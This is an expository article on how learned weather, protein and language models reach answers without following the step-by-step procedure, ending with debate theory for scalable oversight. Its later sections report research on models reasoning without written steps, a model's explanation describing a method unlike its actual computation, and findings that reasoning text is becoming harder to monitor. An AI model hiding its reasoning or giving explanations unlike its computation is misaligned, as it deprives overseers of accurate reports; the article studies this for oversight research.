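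Zhang and colleagues studied three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, all deterministic. Most of them beat ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast on ordinary days but did worse on records. They predicted too few records, and the further the temperature rose above the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

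Part of this pattern would appear even with perfect forecasts of the average. Suppose the temperature tomorrow is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees. The best forecast of the average is 39. If the old record is 39.5 and we score only record-breaking days, this forecast is 1 degree too low when the temperature reaches 40 and 3 degrees too low when it reaches 42. A single physics run produces one possible outcome instead of the average, so it sometimes gives 42. Because selecting cases by their outcome can mislead, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physics model still did better. But this test also compared forecasts of the average with a single physics run.

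Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared AI ensembles with numerical ensembles instead, using forecasts for 2022. They counted how often a heat record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. They also used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record was broken, 0 if not). The score covers all days, so it penalises false alarms as well as missed records.

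| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics model | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| Physics model with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen, a version of GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

A simple statistical correction removes most of the physics model's missed records, so much of its problem was that its forecasts were too similar to one another. The learned models still had better Brier scores than the corrected version. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, then looked at records broken by ever larger margins. As the margin grew, the learned ensembles' lead over the physics ensemble increased for heat but shrank for wind. Even the older deterministic models may contain more information about extremes than is apparent from their raw forecasts.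 *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares the models' potential accuracy, and on that measure GraphCast beats the physics forecast for every kind of record.

The soft cap therefore seems to occur mainly in models that forecast averages, at least for heat. But a local record may be ordinary weather somewhere else. In April 2024 a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the training data contained nothing above 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that GraphCast and AIFS had forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while FuXi's forecast stayed below 33 mm.

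Sun and colleagues attribute the success to "translocation", meaning that the networks had learned from similar storms elsewhere that were at least as strong. They found no evidence that the networks had extrapolated from weaker storms. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. They trained FourCastNet on data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, and it could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, it could forecast category 5 storms there. The network could apply what it had learned about cyclones in one ocean to another, but it had not learned how a storm grows stronger than any in its training data.

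Newer models also get some physical relationships right in strong storms. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested several on 178 cyclones. FGN, a general weather model from Google DeepMind, gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the physics ensemble in about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. Its peak winds were too weak, but wind and pressure varied together much as they do in ECMWF's analyses. Its training had not directly enforced this relationship. WeatherNext Cyclones uses the same kind of network and deals with the weak winds by also training on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones.

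### Small disturbances that fail to grow

Another way to test whether a model has learned the physics is to run the same forecast twice with a tiny difference at the start. In a simulation, the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two because errors in small, fast motions spread to larger ones, which is known as the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that learned models don't reproduce it. In these models, disturbances grow at the same rate whatever their size, so one that starts a thousand times smaller than another stays roughly a thousand times smaller.

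Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict past weather from later conditions. A simulation run in reverse breaks down quickly, because friction and mixing, which normally smooth out small differences, amplify them instead. But a learned model predicted the weather with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

They trace both results to training data that leave out small and fast motions. To test this, they used a simplified system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth of disturbances, but their forecasts were about seven times less accurate.

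Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for different step lengths, behaves similarly. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps reproduces the growth of disturbances more accurately, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days. Some of that loss may come from the network's own errors building up over 24 times as many steps.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without following the small motions. If so, long steps make forecasts more accurate as well as saving computation, and making the network follow the simulation more closely could make its forecasts worse. *Missing the Butterfly* covers models with very different designs. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites a separate study that found that growth in GenCast was too slow at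 the largest and smallest scales.

### Protein shapes without the folding path

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A simulation of folding calculates the forces between the atoms, moves each atom slightly and repeats, typically in steps of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second would take about 5 × 10¹¹ steps. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the final positions of the atoms without calculating the stages in between. It learned from structures measured in experiments rather than from simulations.

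AlphaFold 3 can also predict where another molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein. When told which site to use, it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (about the width of two atoms) of the measured position in over 93 per cent of cases on a standard test. A conventional physics-based program did so in about 60 per cent. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether such predictions depend on the forces that hold the molecule in place.

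The researchers started with a protein called CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the main attractions holding ATP there. AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems still put ATP in the same place. Next they filled the site with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should have pushed ATP out. Two of the systems kept ATP entirely inside the site, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the systems' training data, but three of the four behaved the same way on a protein complex that wasn't in the data.

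The researchers then made these kinds of changes to 285 complexes. AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecule in its original position in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly. Its confidence scores did not reliably identify the errors. Among predictions with confidence above 80, 42 to 52 per cent still had the molecule in its original position, depending on the change.

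These networks also seem to have taken a shortcut in the older sense. They may recognise the type of protein and put the molecule where it usually goes, much as an image classifier can detect cows by looking for grass. They still respond somewhat to chemistry, though. When Masters and colleagues altered a sugar step by step so that it no longer fitted its site, one system moved it out after the first change, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually.

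Masters and colleagues relied on chemical principles to decide where the molecule should go, whereas Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, included 15 proteins that experiments have shown can switch to a different shape. When they changed the amino acids at places known to cause the switch, AlphaFold 3 still mostly predicted the original shape. In a larger set of 200 proteins, the predicted overall shape of single-chain proteins stayed the same on average even after they replaced 40 per cent of the amino acids with disruptive ones. ESMFold, which doesn't compare a protein with related ones as AlphaFold does, was more sensitive to the changes, but Feldman and colleagues could not say whether its altered shapes were correct.

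### Checking the answers against the world

A weather forecast comes with no certificate that proves it correct, so the only basis for trusting one without running the simulation is the network's track record. Running the simulation would not settle much, because it is also an approximation, and when the two disagree, the network is often closer to what happens.

A weather model builds a track record quickly. One that runs four times a day makes 1,460 global forecasts a year, and the outcome of each is known within about two weeks. Scoring them takes little extra work, because weather services need the same observations to start the next forecast. Researchers can also keep the test separate from the training. Alet and colleagues fixed the design of their hurricane model using storms from 2022 and tested it on later years, each time with a version trained only on earlier data.

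The results of a forecast comparison can depend on what researchers count as the truth. No instrument measures every grid cell, so researchers usually compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather that itself depends on a physics model. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that rankings of deterministic models could reverse when they changed only the reconstruction. Wessel and colleagues repeated their comparison using weather station readings, which confirmed their results. For hurricanes, Alet and colleagues used a database of observed storms compiled by experts.

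A track record is much weaker evidence about rare events. Sun and colleagues estimate that rain like Dubai's falls there about once in 150 years. Combining many places provides more cases, but not all of them are independent, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells. The networks may also succeed on local extremes by learning from stronger storms elsewhere. If so, that success is poor evidence of how they would handle a storm stronger than any in the training data. Like the Go networks, they could perform well on average and still have a particular weakness.

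Results from a single event can also be misleading. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's model did best up to 72 hours ahead in its first live test, on Hurricane Erin, whereas evacuation decisions depend on forecasts three to five days ahead. Across the storms of 2023 and 2024, however, the model was also far more accurate than the physics ensemble at five days.

Researchers are now applying similar networks to decades of future climate, where the outcome comes too late to be useful as a check. A thousand good ten-day forecasts do not show that a model will respond correctly to more carbon dioxide. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the missing small-scale physics may matter most for these projections. They point to simplified learned models that lacked some of the relevant variables and responded wrongly when outside conditions changed.

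An experiment can settle whether a predicted protein structure is right, but it takes far more work than checking a weather forecast against a thermometer, and researchers often use a prediction to avoid or postpone the experiment. The proteins with measured structures are also not a random sample of the proteins people want to design, so a model's accuracy on the first group may not carry over to the second. Some errors, such as two atoms in the same place, are visible without an experiment, but a structure without such errors can still be wrong.

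Agreement between several networks is also weak evidence that their answer is right. The drug zovegalisib binds its target protein in a pocket away from the usual ATP site. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* reports that every system tested got the protein's overall fold right but put the drug in the ATP site, about 16 ångströms from its true position. Only the measured structure revealed the error. In weather, Zhang and colleagues found that learned models tended to go wrong on the same records, perhaps because they had trained on the same data.

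A second forecast is more useful if it comes from a different method. Alet and colleagues found that their hurricane model's errors overlapped with those of physics models no more than the physics models' errors overlapped with one another, and often less. Adding the learned model to the forecasts that the US National Hurricane Center averages reduced errors in a storm's path by 28 per cent on average and errors in its strength by 6 per cent. At longer ranges, the physics-based average still predicted strength better than the learned model alone. Weather centres can make this comparison because they still have the computing power to run the simulation, and ECMWF continues to run its physics model alongside AIFS.

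## Language models that answer without writing out steps

Chess networks and weather models produce answers without any explanation. A language model can write out its steps for a reader to check, but it also answers many questions without doing so. If it explains such an answer afterwards, the explanation may describe a different method from the one that produced the answer.

### Arithmetic from thousands of small rules

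People usually work out 226 − 68 on paper by subtracting column by column from the right, borrowing where necessary. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models answer such questions without writing out steps. It focuses on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. The model reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it never receives the separate digits that column subtraction uses.

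The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, and the second half of the network builds up the answer there. These parts accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance.

The researchers next looked at *neurons*, the units that make up a layer, in the second half of the network. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the answers right, with most of them each following a simple rule of its own. One becomes active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a feature of the question, such as whether the first number is even.

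None of these rules gives the answer by itself, but together they can single it out. Suppose a model has just three rules for 226 − 68, and each adds one point to the answers it favours. The first is the range rule from Llama 3, and the other two are hypothetical:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 165 | Ends in 8 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
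| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The real model has about 3,200 important neurons for each of the four basic operations, with some overlap between them. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to types of rule they had defined. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one type of rule, accuracy on the questions to which that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other questions fell less. Neither accuracy fell to zero, because the remaining rules still favoured the right answer.

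On average, more rule-following neurons applied to the questions Llama 3 got wrong than to the ones it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But on the questions it got wrong, those neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct number. A second person can find the column where a subtraction on paper went wrong, but an error in Llama 3 may be only a slightly lower total over thousands of small contributions.

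This method saves only written tokens. On paper, 226 − 68 takes three column subtractions, while a pass through Llama 3 8B takes roughly 16 billion operations per token, spread over 32 layers. Training still favours the method because the model has to produce the whole answer as one token. Nikankin and colleagues also tracked a second model, Pythia-6.9B, during training and found that the rules built up gradually, with no sign that the model had relied on another method earlier. They caution that models that read numbers digit by digit might do arithmetic differently.

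### An explanation of a different method

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5.

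The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the standard method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This was not the method the researchers had found by tracing the model's computation.

A model's explanation can differ from how it computed the answer without any intention to mislead. The model generates the explanation in a separate computation, token by token, after the answer is already in the text. It learned to explain addition from texts that explain how people add. Ordinary training text doesn't describe what happens in the model's own layers, so it wouldn't teach the model to report that.

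The mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation is harmless for 36 + 59, since a reader can use the school method to confirm that the answer is 95. It matters more to someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes. A person using the school method is most likely to go wrong when there is a carry. A model that combines a rough size with a last digit would be out by ten if its estimate were too far off, and that could happen in a sum with no carry, such as 32 + 57. An auditor who believed the explanation would focus on sums with carries and could miss these errors.

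The mismatch also matters when the reference procedure is too long to write out. Readers then can't work through the steps themselves and have to rely on a summary, which may not describe how the model got its answer.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more closely connected to that answer than an explanation written afterward, because each later token can depend on it. But if the model can solve the problem in a single pass, it could reach the same answer without the written steps, and they may have little to do with how it got there. How much a reader can learn from the steps therefore depends partly on how much the model can do without them.

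### Several steps in one pass

A single sum needs few steps under any method, so it doesn't show whether a model can carry out a long chain of steps internally. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this with short chains of addition and subtraction. A typical problem is to find c, given the lines a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from random weights on problems of up to five lines, using remainders after division by 23 to keep the numbers small.

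When the lines always came in the order of the calculation, the model correctly solved every problem of the lengths it had trained on, 99 per cent of six-line problems and nearly 90 per cent of seven-line problems. Activation patching showed that the model computes each line's result at the end of that line and passes it to the next line in later layers.

Lin and colleagues confirmed this by limiting how far back each token could attend. Each line takes six tokens. The model failed completely when a token could attend only to itself and the five before it, but accuracy recovered quickly once the window extended into the previous line.

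This model carries out every step of the reference procedure internally, one after another, without writing them out. Each step uses further layers, so the number of layers limits how long a chain the model can follow. By contrast, the transformers that learned to merge shuffles also reduced the number of serial steps.

The method stopped working when Lin and colleagues shuffled the lines during training. The model then had to identify the first line before it could calculate. It still solved all the two-line problems, but only 43 per cent of the five-line problems, even when the test presented the lines in the right order.

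Most of the failures involved lines that subtract an earlier result from a number, such as b = 10 − a. If no line does this, a model can ignore the intermediate results and string the numbers together. In the example above, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is the right value of c. Now suppose the second line is b = 10 − a. The correct calculation gives a = 8, b = 2 and c = 6, but stringing the numbers together in the same way gives 6 + 2 − 10 + 4 = 2. The model's accuracy fell steeply as the number of such lines increased:

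| Length of problem | No such lines | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lines | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 lines | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 lines | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

This is not apparent from the overall figure of 43 per cent for five-line problems. In the original data, a quarter of the later lines subtract an earlier result, so about 32 per cent of five-line problems contain no such line. Most of the model's correct answers come from those problems. Its method is a shortcut in both senses, because it skips steps and relies on a pattern that happens to hold in many of the training examples.

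Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in large language models from 2024. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with about 70 billion weights to answer three-line problems immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent on problems without such subtractions to about 30 per cent on those with two. The order of the lines affected accuracy much less. GPT-4o did better on nine-line problems without these subtractions than on three-line problems with two of them.

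The researchers conclude that the large models probably string the numbers together too. They inferred this from the models' answers, without looking inside them, so this conclusion is less certain than their account of the small model. Newer models may also do better. Still, the comparison between nine lines and three shows that the number of steps in the reference procedure poorly predicts what a model can do in one pass.

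### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human minutes

To compare models across many kinds of problem, researchers usually measure each task by how long it takes people. A model's *no-chain-of-thought time horizon* is the length of the tasks, measured this way, that it gets right half the time without writing out any reasoning.

To estimate it, researchers give a model many questions, find or estimate how long each takes a person, and fit a curve to the results. If a question takes people h minutes, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

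p = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^β)

where H is the horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as questions get longer. When h = H, the chance is one half. With a horizon of three minutes and β = 1, a model would solve 75 per cent of one-minute questions and 25 per cent of nine-minute questions. A horizon of three minutes therefore does not mean that the model can be relied on for every three-minute question, or that it always fails on longer ones.

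Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. The models had to answer with just a number. Greenblatt began the Anthropic models' replies with the word "Answer:" so that they could not write out steps first. Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, estimated how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for a selective American mathematics exam.

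One of the problems is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so there are 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 pairings. Opus 4.5 answered this correctly, but it did not correctly count the three-digit palindromes divisible by 11, of which there are eight. Both problems have an estimated solving time of three to four minutes, and Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems in that range when the prompt contained the problem five times.

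A companion post from the same month puts the model's horizon on mathematics at 3.5 minutes and finds that the best models' horizon had doubled about every nine months.

Memorisation can inflate such estimates, because a model that has seen a problem and its answer in training doesn't have to solve it. Greenblatt first tried several better-known collections of problems, and Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 per cent right without working. Its success there was unrelated to how hard the problems were, which suggests it had memorised the answers. On the 907 problems, its success rate fell smoothly as estimated difficulty rose. That makes widespread memorisation unlikely, although Greenblatt thinks some of the answers were probably in the training data.

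### Filler text that helps

Opus 4.5 solved more of these problems when the prompt contained useless extra text. Greenblatt added a line that counted from 1 to 300 after the problem, and accuracy rose from 45 to 51 per cent. Three hundred words of dummy Latin worked just as well, and so did repeating the problem. The effect was smaller in some models and almost absent in others:

| Model | Problem only | With counting to 300 | With the problem given five times |
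|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7% | 10.3% | 10.1% |

Filler contains no information about the problem, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. Every layer does another set of calculations at each extra token, and later positions can use the results. This increases the total computation but adds very little serial depth, because the filler is fixed in advance and can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first the way a written intermediate step can.

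Filler should therefore help most with problems that split into independent parts. For example, a model could work on both brackets of (77 + 56) − (35 × 23) at the same time. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, filler that counted to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8 to 58.7 per cent, about twice the gain on competition problems. Greenblatt couldn't tell whether filler helps with anything besides arithmetic, and did not look inside the models to see what they compute during the filler.

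Claude Opus 3, released in 2024, was the first model in Greenblatt's tests to benefit measurably from filler, so the ability had existed for well over a year before the tests. Earlier research had found no such benefit in models released before 2024. The effect also varies between companies' models. Filler reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 53 to 32 per cent, but repeating the problem raised it to 68 per cent.

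Greenblatt estimates that the benefit is usually about 0.4 doublings of the time horizon, or a factor of 1.3. The gain is modest, but it means that a longer text does not necessarily show more of the reasoning. A reader who sees the numbers from 1 to 300 learns nothing about the calculations the model carried out over them.

### A broader estimate

In a larger study from June 2026, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, the use of software tools and questions related to AI safety. GPT-5.5's time horizon was about three minutes.

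The study also used a scale that does not depend on human working times. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini tried each question eight times with written reasoning, and the researchers recorded the fewest reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens.

| Scale | GPT-5.5 without written reasoning | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
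|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | about 3 minutes | 373 days | 167–691 days |
| Tokens written by o3-mini | about 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341–571 days |

The figures of three minutes for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 minutes for the older Opus 4.5 can both be correct, because the two studies used different questions and different groups of people. Ward and colleagues timed people who had a calculator, while Greenblatt estimated times for strong mathematics students.

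Earlier research found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models are allowed to write out their reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

The human times are rough. The researchers had measurements or ran small trials for some benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of real times. The doubling time stayed similar when they used only questions with measured times, and when they left out any one model. They acknowledge that the results partly measure memory, since some questions ask for facts, but they think there are enough reasoning questions to make the main figure a good, if imperfect, measure of reasoning.

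The estimates could also be too low because reasoning models have had little practice at answering without writing out steps, so an instruction to do so may make them perform worse than they could. Ward and colleagues stress that they measured how much reasoning a model could do unseen. They don't claim that models hide their reasoning in ordinary use, and some models write out steps even when they don't need them.

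### Where the ability comes from

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) suggests why more pretraining might lead to more unwritten reasoning. Companies have increased pretraining partly by making models larger, and a larger model does more computation for each token it writes. It can therefore do more of its reasoning between tokens, without writing it out.

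OpenAI took a series of models whose pretraining computation differed by a factor of about 100 and trained them all on the same reasoning tasks. The researchers then measured how well a second AI system could predict properties of a model's behaviour from its text, such as whether it had used a hint. A smaller model with longer written reasoning could nearly match a larger model with shorter reasoning and was easier to monitor, but it used more computation. The researchers trained each size only once, and one of the models didn't fit the pattern.

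A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues, links the ability more directly to *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The study found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing out steps. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability.

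Part of the explanation may be that books and web pages often give a result without the steps behind it. To predict the token after "226 − 68 =", a model must work out or remember the answer within one pass, so learning to do this more often improves its predictions. If so, developers can't easily avoid the ability, because the purpose of pretraining is to improve prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and argues that all the leading companies should publish both measures for their models.

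Wang, Low and colleagues also found that two other parts of training, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text, can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This could make the written reasoning less informative in a separate way, since a model might then leave out steps it had taken.

### A jump in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release, reported in December 2026 that unwritten reasoning had increased sharply. According to ifeng's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The highest figure for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

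An increase from 6 to 40 minutes is about 2.7 doublings, which would have taken nearly three years at the rate Ward and colleagues measured. They had projected a horizon of about 7 minutes for 2028 and 25 minutes for 2030. AISI used different problems and a different comparison group, so its figures don't refute the earlier trend, but the gap between Astra and the previous models comes from AISI's own tests.

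The 40 minutes are an estimate of the problems' difficulty, and contamination could make the figure too high. Competition problems circulate widely with their solutions, and a model that recognises a 40-minute problem may need almost no calculation. A check like Greenblatt's can detect that a model has memorised most of a collection, but it is much less likely to detect memorisation of a few of the hardest problems, which strongly affect a long horizon.

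According to a press report that draganover cites, Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes its internal values through the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping increases serial depth without adding weights. If the report is correct, this extra depth may also explain part of Astra's advantage, since depth has grown only slowly in models with public weights.

Other evidence agrees with the mathematics results. OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes the model's tests, reports that its written reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to the post *astra is hard to monitor*. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the AISI findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster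 than they had expected. Companies commonly use one AI system to review another's actions and reasoning text, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and this review is less useful when the text is less informative.

Future models might not use written reasoning at all. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for its May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text.

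### Why minutes are not steps

People use shortcuts too, so the time they take on a problem depends on the best method they happen to find. A horizon of 40 minutes therefore shouldn't be read as a value of T, the number of steps in the reference procedure. Even for a simple problem, the reference procedure can be much longer than the method a person uses. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, but someone who notices that they form 50 pairs, each with a sum of 101, gets 5,050 in a few seconds.

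Tools also change how long a task takes a person. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes many steps on paper, but the people in Ward and colleagues' study could have used a calculator and finished in seconds. Conversely, a person may spend several minutes trying to recall a fact that a model retrieves at once, even though answering the question takes hardly any reasoning.

The number of steps a person needs is also a poor guide to how those steps fit into a network. To name the capital of the country where a particular bridge stands, a model must first retrieve the country and then its capital. It can do both in one pass only if the capital is available in a layer after the one that supplies the country. Otherwise, the model fails on a question that a person can answer in a few seconds. The same model may succeed on a long calculation if it can do the parts in parallel.

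Counting the tokens o3-mini needs comes closer to counting steps, since each token is part of its written working. But 1,500 tokens is not a count of T either, because o3-mini may repeat itself or try an approach that fails, and a single token can stand for several operations the model did internally.

These results are far from the largest gaps. At roughly one step per second, 40 minutes of human work is 2,400 steps, which a second person could repeat within the hour. The method can't reveal much larger savings because it relies on questions that people can solve in a time someone can measure or estimate. If a model had a shortcut for a procedure of 10¹² steps, there would be no human working time to compare it with.

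## Theory: why checking every step fails when the shortcut is much shorter

A person can't repeat a procedure of 10¹² steps but can check one of them. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so a single check is enough if someone reliably points out a wrong step. In debate, a second AI system does this and wins by finding a mistake in the first system's work.

The analysis in the 2018 proposal for debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, asked what happens when the honest debater's computing power and the judge's time are both limited. One of their examples is an AI system that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, so every passage matters, but lawyers can't read a whole contract each time the system needs feedback in training.

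### One disputed step

The debate is about the result of a program, which here means a set of instructions in ordinary language. For example, a researcher might ask for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, leave out any with clear flaws in their methods, and combine the results. The human-judgement oracle determines whether a flaw is clear.

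Call the debaters the proposer and the critic. Both have learned a lot about people's opinions in training, so they predict what a person would say at each such step. Only the judge asks real people. If the program takes T steps, the debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer carries out the program and writes down the result of every step.
2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, using the earlier results it depends on and at most one question to a person. The proposer wins if the step is right, and the critic wins if it is wrong.

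Suppose the program adds up the column of 1,024 entries whose true total is 36, and the proposer claims 38. The proposer has to write down every running total, so at least one step must be wrong. Say the total before row 700 is 21 and the entry in that row is −1, but the proposer writes 22 instead of 20. The critic adds up the column too and sees that its totals first differ from the proposer's at row 700. The judge reads that entry and the totals before and after it, and the critic wins.

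Although no certificate would have let the judge skip the other 1,023 entries, the judge can skip them here because the critic has read them all and would have won by reporting any error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. An honest proposer makes no errors for the critic to find, and an honest critic can run the program to find the first wrong step in the proposer's record. The honest debater needs about T log T steps, where T is the length of the record and the logarithm comes from keeping track of the debater's place in it. The number of questions put to people stays constant as T grows.

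In another version, the proposer states only the program's state at the halfway point instead of writing out the full record, and the critic says which half contains the error. They repeat this on that half until one step is left, which takes about 40 rounds for a program of 10¹² steps. This saves a lot of text but no computation, because both debaters still have to run the program to know what to say.

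Complexity theorists already had ways for a weak checker to verify the work of a single, much more powerful system. But the main theorems behind those methods become false when some steps depend on a black box, such as a person whose judgement nobody can write as a formula. Making two systems compete avoids this problem.

### When people disagree about a step

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also analyse debates in which the oracle's answers are random. At each step the proposer states a probability, such as a three in four chance that a person would see a flaw, and the debaters jointly draw a random number to decide which answer the program continues with. The critic can stop the debate to challenge the stated probability. If it does, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who see a flaw with the proposer's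 figure.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose a contract of 1,000 clauses counts as unsafe if a rater sees a loophole in any of them. If the true chance is zero for every clause and the proposer outputs 0.1 per cent for each, every error is too small to notice, but together they raise the chance that the program classifies the contract as unsafe from zero to 63 per cent.

The proof therefore uses a number K, which measures how much small changes in the oracle's probabilities can change the final answer. The number of questions people must answer grows as K². In the contract example, K is at least 632, so K² is at least about 400,000, and having people read all 1,000 clauses would be easier. The method saves human effort on long programs only if K is well below the square root of T.

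The constants are also large. Even with K = 1, the formula in the proof requires about 20 million verdicts on the disputed question. That number doesn't grow with the length of the program, but a constant number can still be far from practical.

### A record too long to write

The honest debater has to carry out all T steps, so the theorems don't help when T is too large for the AI system itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem. A 2024 follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why it could arise in practice. A language model might learn heuristics in training that answer a question in t steps, while an argument that people can check takes T steps, with T about as large as the model's training dataset. The post's example is t = T^(1/100).

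The exponent in this example is only an illustration. With T = 10¹³, roughly the number of tokens in a large training dataset, it would mean that the model answers in 1.3 steps. Much smaller powers cause the same trouble:

| Size of the gap | Steps the model takes if T = 10¹³ |
|---|---|
| T = t² | about 3.2 million |
| T = t³ | about 21,500 |
| T = t⁴ | about 1,800 |
| T = t¹⁰⁰ | about 1.3 |

A computer can do 3.2 million simple steps in a fraction of a second, but writing out 10¹³ steps at 100 a second would take it about 3,200 years.

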